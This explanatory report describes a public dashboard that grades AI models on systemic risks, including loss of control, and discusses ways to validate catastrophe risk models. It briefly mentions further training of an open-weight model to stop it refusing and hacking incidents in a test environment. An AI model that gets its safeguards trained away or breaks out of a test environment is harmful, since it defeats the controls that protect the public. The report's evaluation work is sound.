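Public tests make it easier to compare companies, but somebody has to decide how to combine the results. The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lets users make some of these decisions. Published in September, it grades AI models on the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

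The team gave 18 models 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks. To make memorised answers less useful, it graded the models on reworded items and on versions set in invented workplaces. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. Users can view either a model's average score or a worst-case score, which counts only its least safe response to each item.

The worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower. Claude Sonnet 5 falls from 88 to 73, and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 72 to 36. But no model moves more than two places in the ranking, so the order of the models depends much less on this choice than the size of the gaps between them does.

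Another setting has a greater effect. A slider determines how much a model's general capability counts against it:

$$\text{score}(w)=s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w},$$

where $s$ is the safety score, $c$ is capability on a scale of 0 to 100 and $w$ is the weight on capability. Suppose a strong model has $s=88$ and $c=55$, while a weak one has $s=72$ and $c=10$. With no weight on capability, the strong model leads by 88 to 72. With equal weights, it trails by 63 to 80. Both orders are reasonable, because a capable model that usually refuses may be more or less dangerous than a weak one that often complies. The test results can't determine the right value of $w$.

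Users can also view grades by company instead of by model. Anthropic has the best company grade, a B+, but that grade covers only Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It leaves out the more capable Opus and Mythos models, which matter more for the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's own reports. A company's grade therefore depends partly on which of its models were tested.

None of the grades reflects how many people use a model or what happens after a harmful answer. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120b has an average score of 83.5, almost the same as the 83.7 for its closed model GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests did not include further training of the open model to stop it refusing. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. Emmerson and colleagues say the dashboard is neither a complete measure of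 systemic risk nor a certificate of safety.

### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

The usual way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. This is not yet possible for AI catastrophes, and waiting for enough of them would defeat the purpose of estimating the risk. Jackson and colleagues discuss several partial checks.

Analysts can backtest a risk model on less severe harms, such as ransomware, by checking whether it would have predicted past losses. A correct total would not prove that the shares are right. If losses doubled, a model that attributed the whole rise to more gangs and one that attributed it to a higher success rate would both match the total. Analysts would need counts of attempts as well as losses to tell which was right. Accurate ransomware predictions would also be weak evidence that the model is right about a rare biological attack, which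 has different steps.

Trials can test a risk model one step at a time. If the model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task, researchers can recruit novices and measure the effect. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of partial validation underexplored.

Sensitivity analysis shows which estimates most need this kind of test. In the earlier example with two routes to catastrophe, the API route accounted for about 71% of the risk. If the chance of a serious attempt through the API were 1% instead of 10%, the route's share would fall to 20%. Rough figures are good enough for estimates that barely affect the result, but one with this much influence needs better evidence.

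Analysts can also use Shapley values, as Jackson and colleagues suggest, to check whether the causes keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. A stable order shows that the risk model is at least internally coherent, but not that the order is correct. Kasirzadeh describes this difference with two terms from the social sciences, calling a measurement reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it should. A risk model that omits open weights could rank the remaining causes consistently and still miss the most important one.

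Comparing several risk models can reveal such omissions if their builders made different assumptions. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ by a factor of ten, yet both could imply that screening DNA orders would help more than improving a chatbot's filter. Weather forecasters also average their models, giving more weight to those with better records. Nobody can weight models of AI catastrophes this way, and agreement between them means less if they all rely on the same benchmarks and experts.

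### Conclusions that survive an error of ten times

Suppose that analysts may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction about each source of risk. Mengesha and colleagues represent such errors with log-normal distributions, in which being ten times too high is as likely as being ten times too low. If the errors for two sources are independent and each estimate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, their ratio has a 95% chance of being within a factor of

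$$10^{\sqrt{2}}\approx 26.$$

An analyst can therefore be fairly confident about which of two sources is larger if one estimate is at least 26 times the other. In the detection bias example, the estimates were 100 open-weight incidents and 50 API incidents. With errors this large, there is about a one in three chance that the API was really the larger source.

Some comparisons are much more robust because the uncertain number affects both sides equally. If one filter lets through 5% of dangerous requests and another lets through 20%, the first lets through a quarter as many, whether attackers send ten requests or ten thousand. This assumes that attackers send the same requests to both and don't move to another channel. Conclusions about which parts an attack needs can also be robust when the attack's probability is uncertain. Cutting off a test environment from the internet would have prevented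 Anthropic's hacking incidents, however unlikely they were.

A small marginal risk is much harder to establish. Suppose the annual risk is 1% without an AI model and 1.1% with it. If analysts estimate the two risks separately and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, they can't tell whether the AI model raises or lowers the risk. They can do better if they use the same risk model for both cases and have good evidence for the one step that changes.

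Estimates this uncertain also can't show whether a company meets a precise limit. In their work on incidents, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That rule would exclude Anthropic's August figures for novel weapons.
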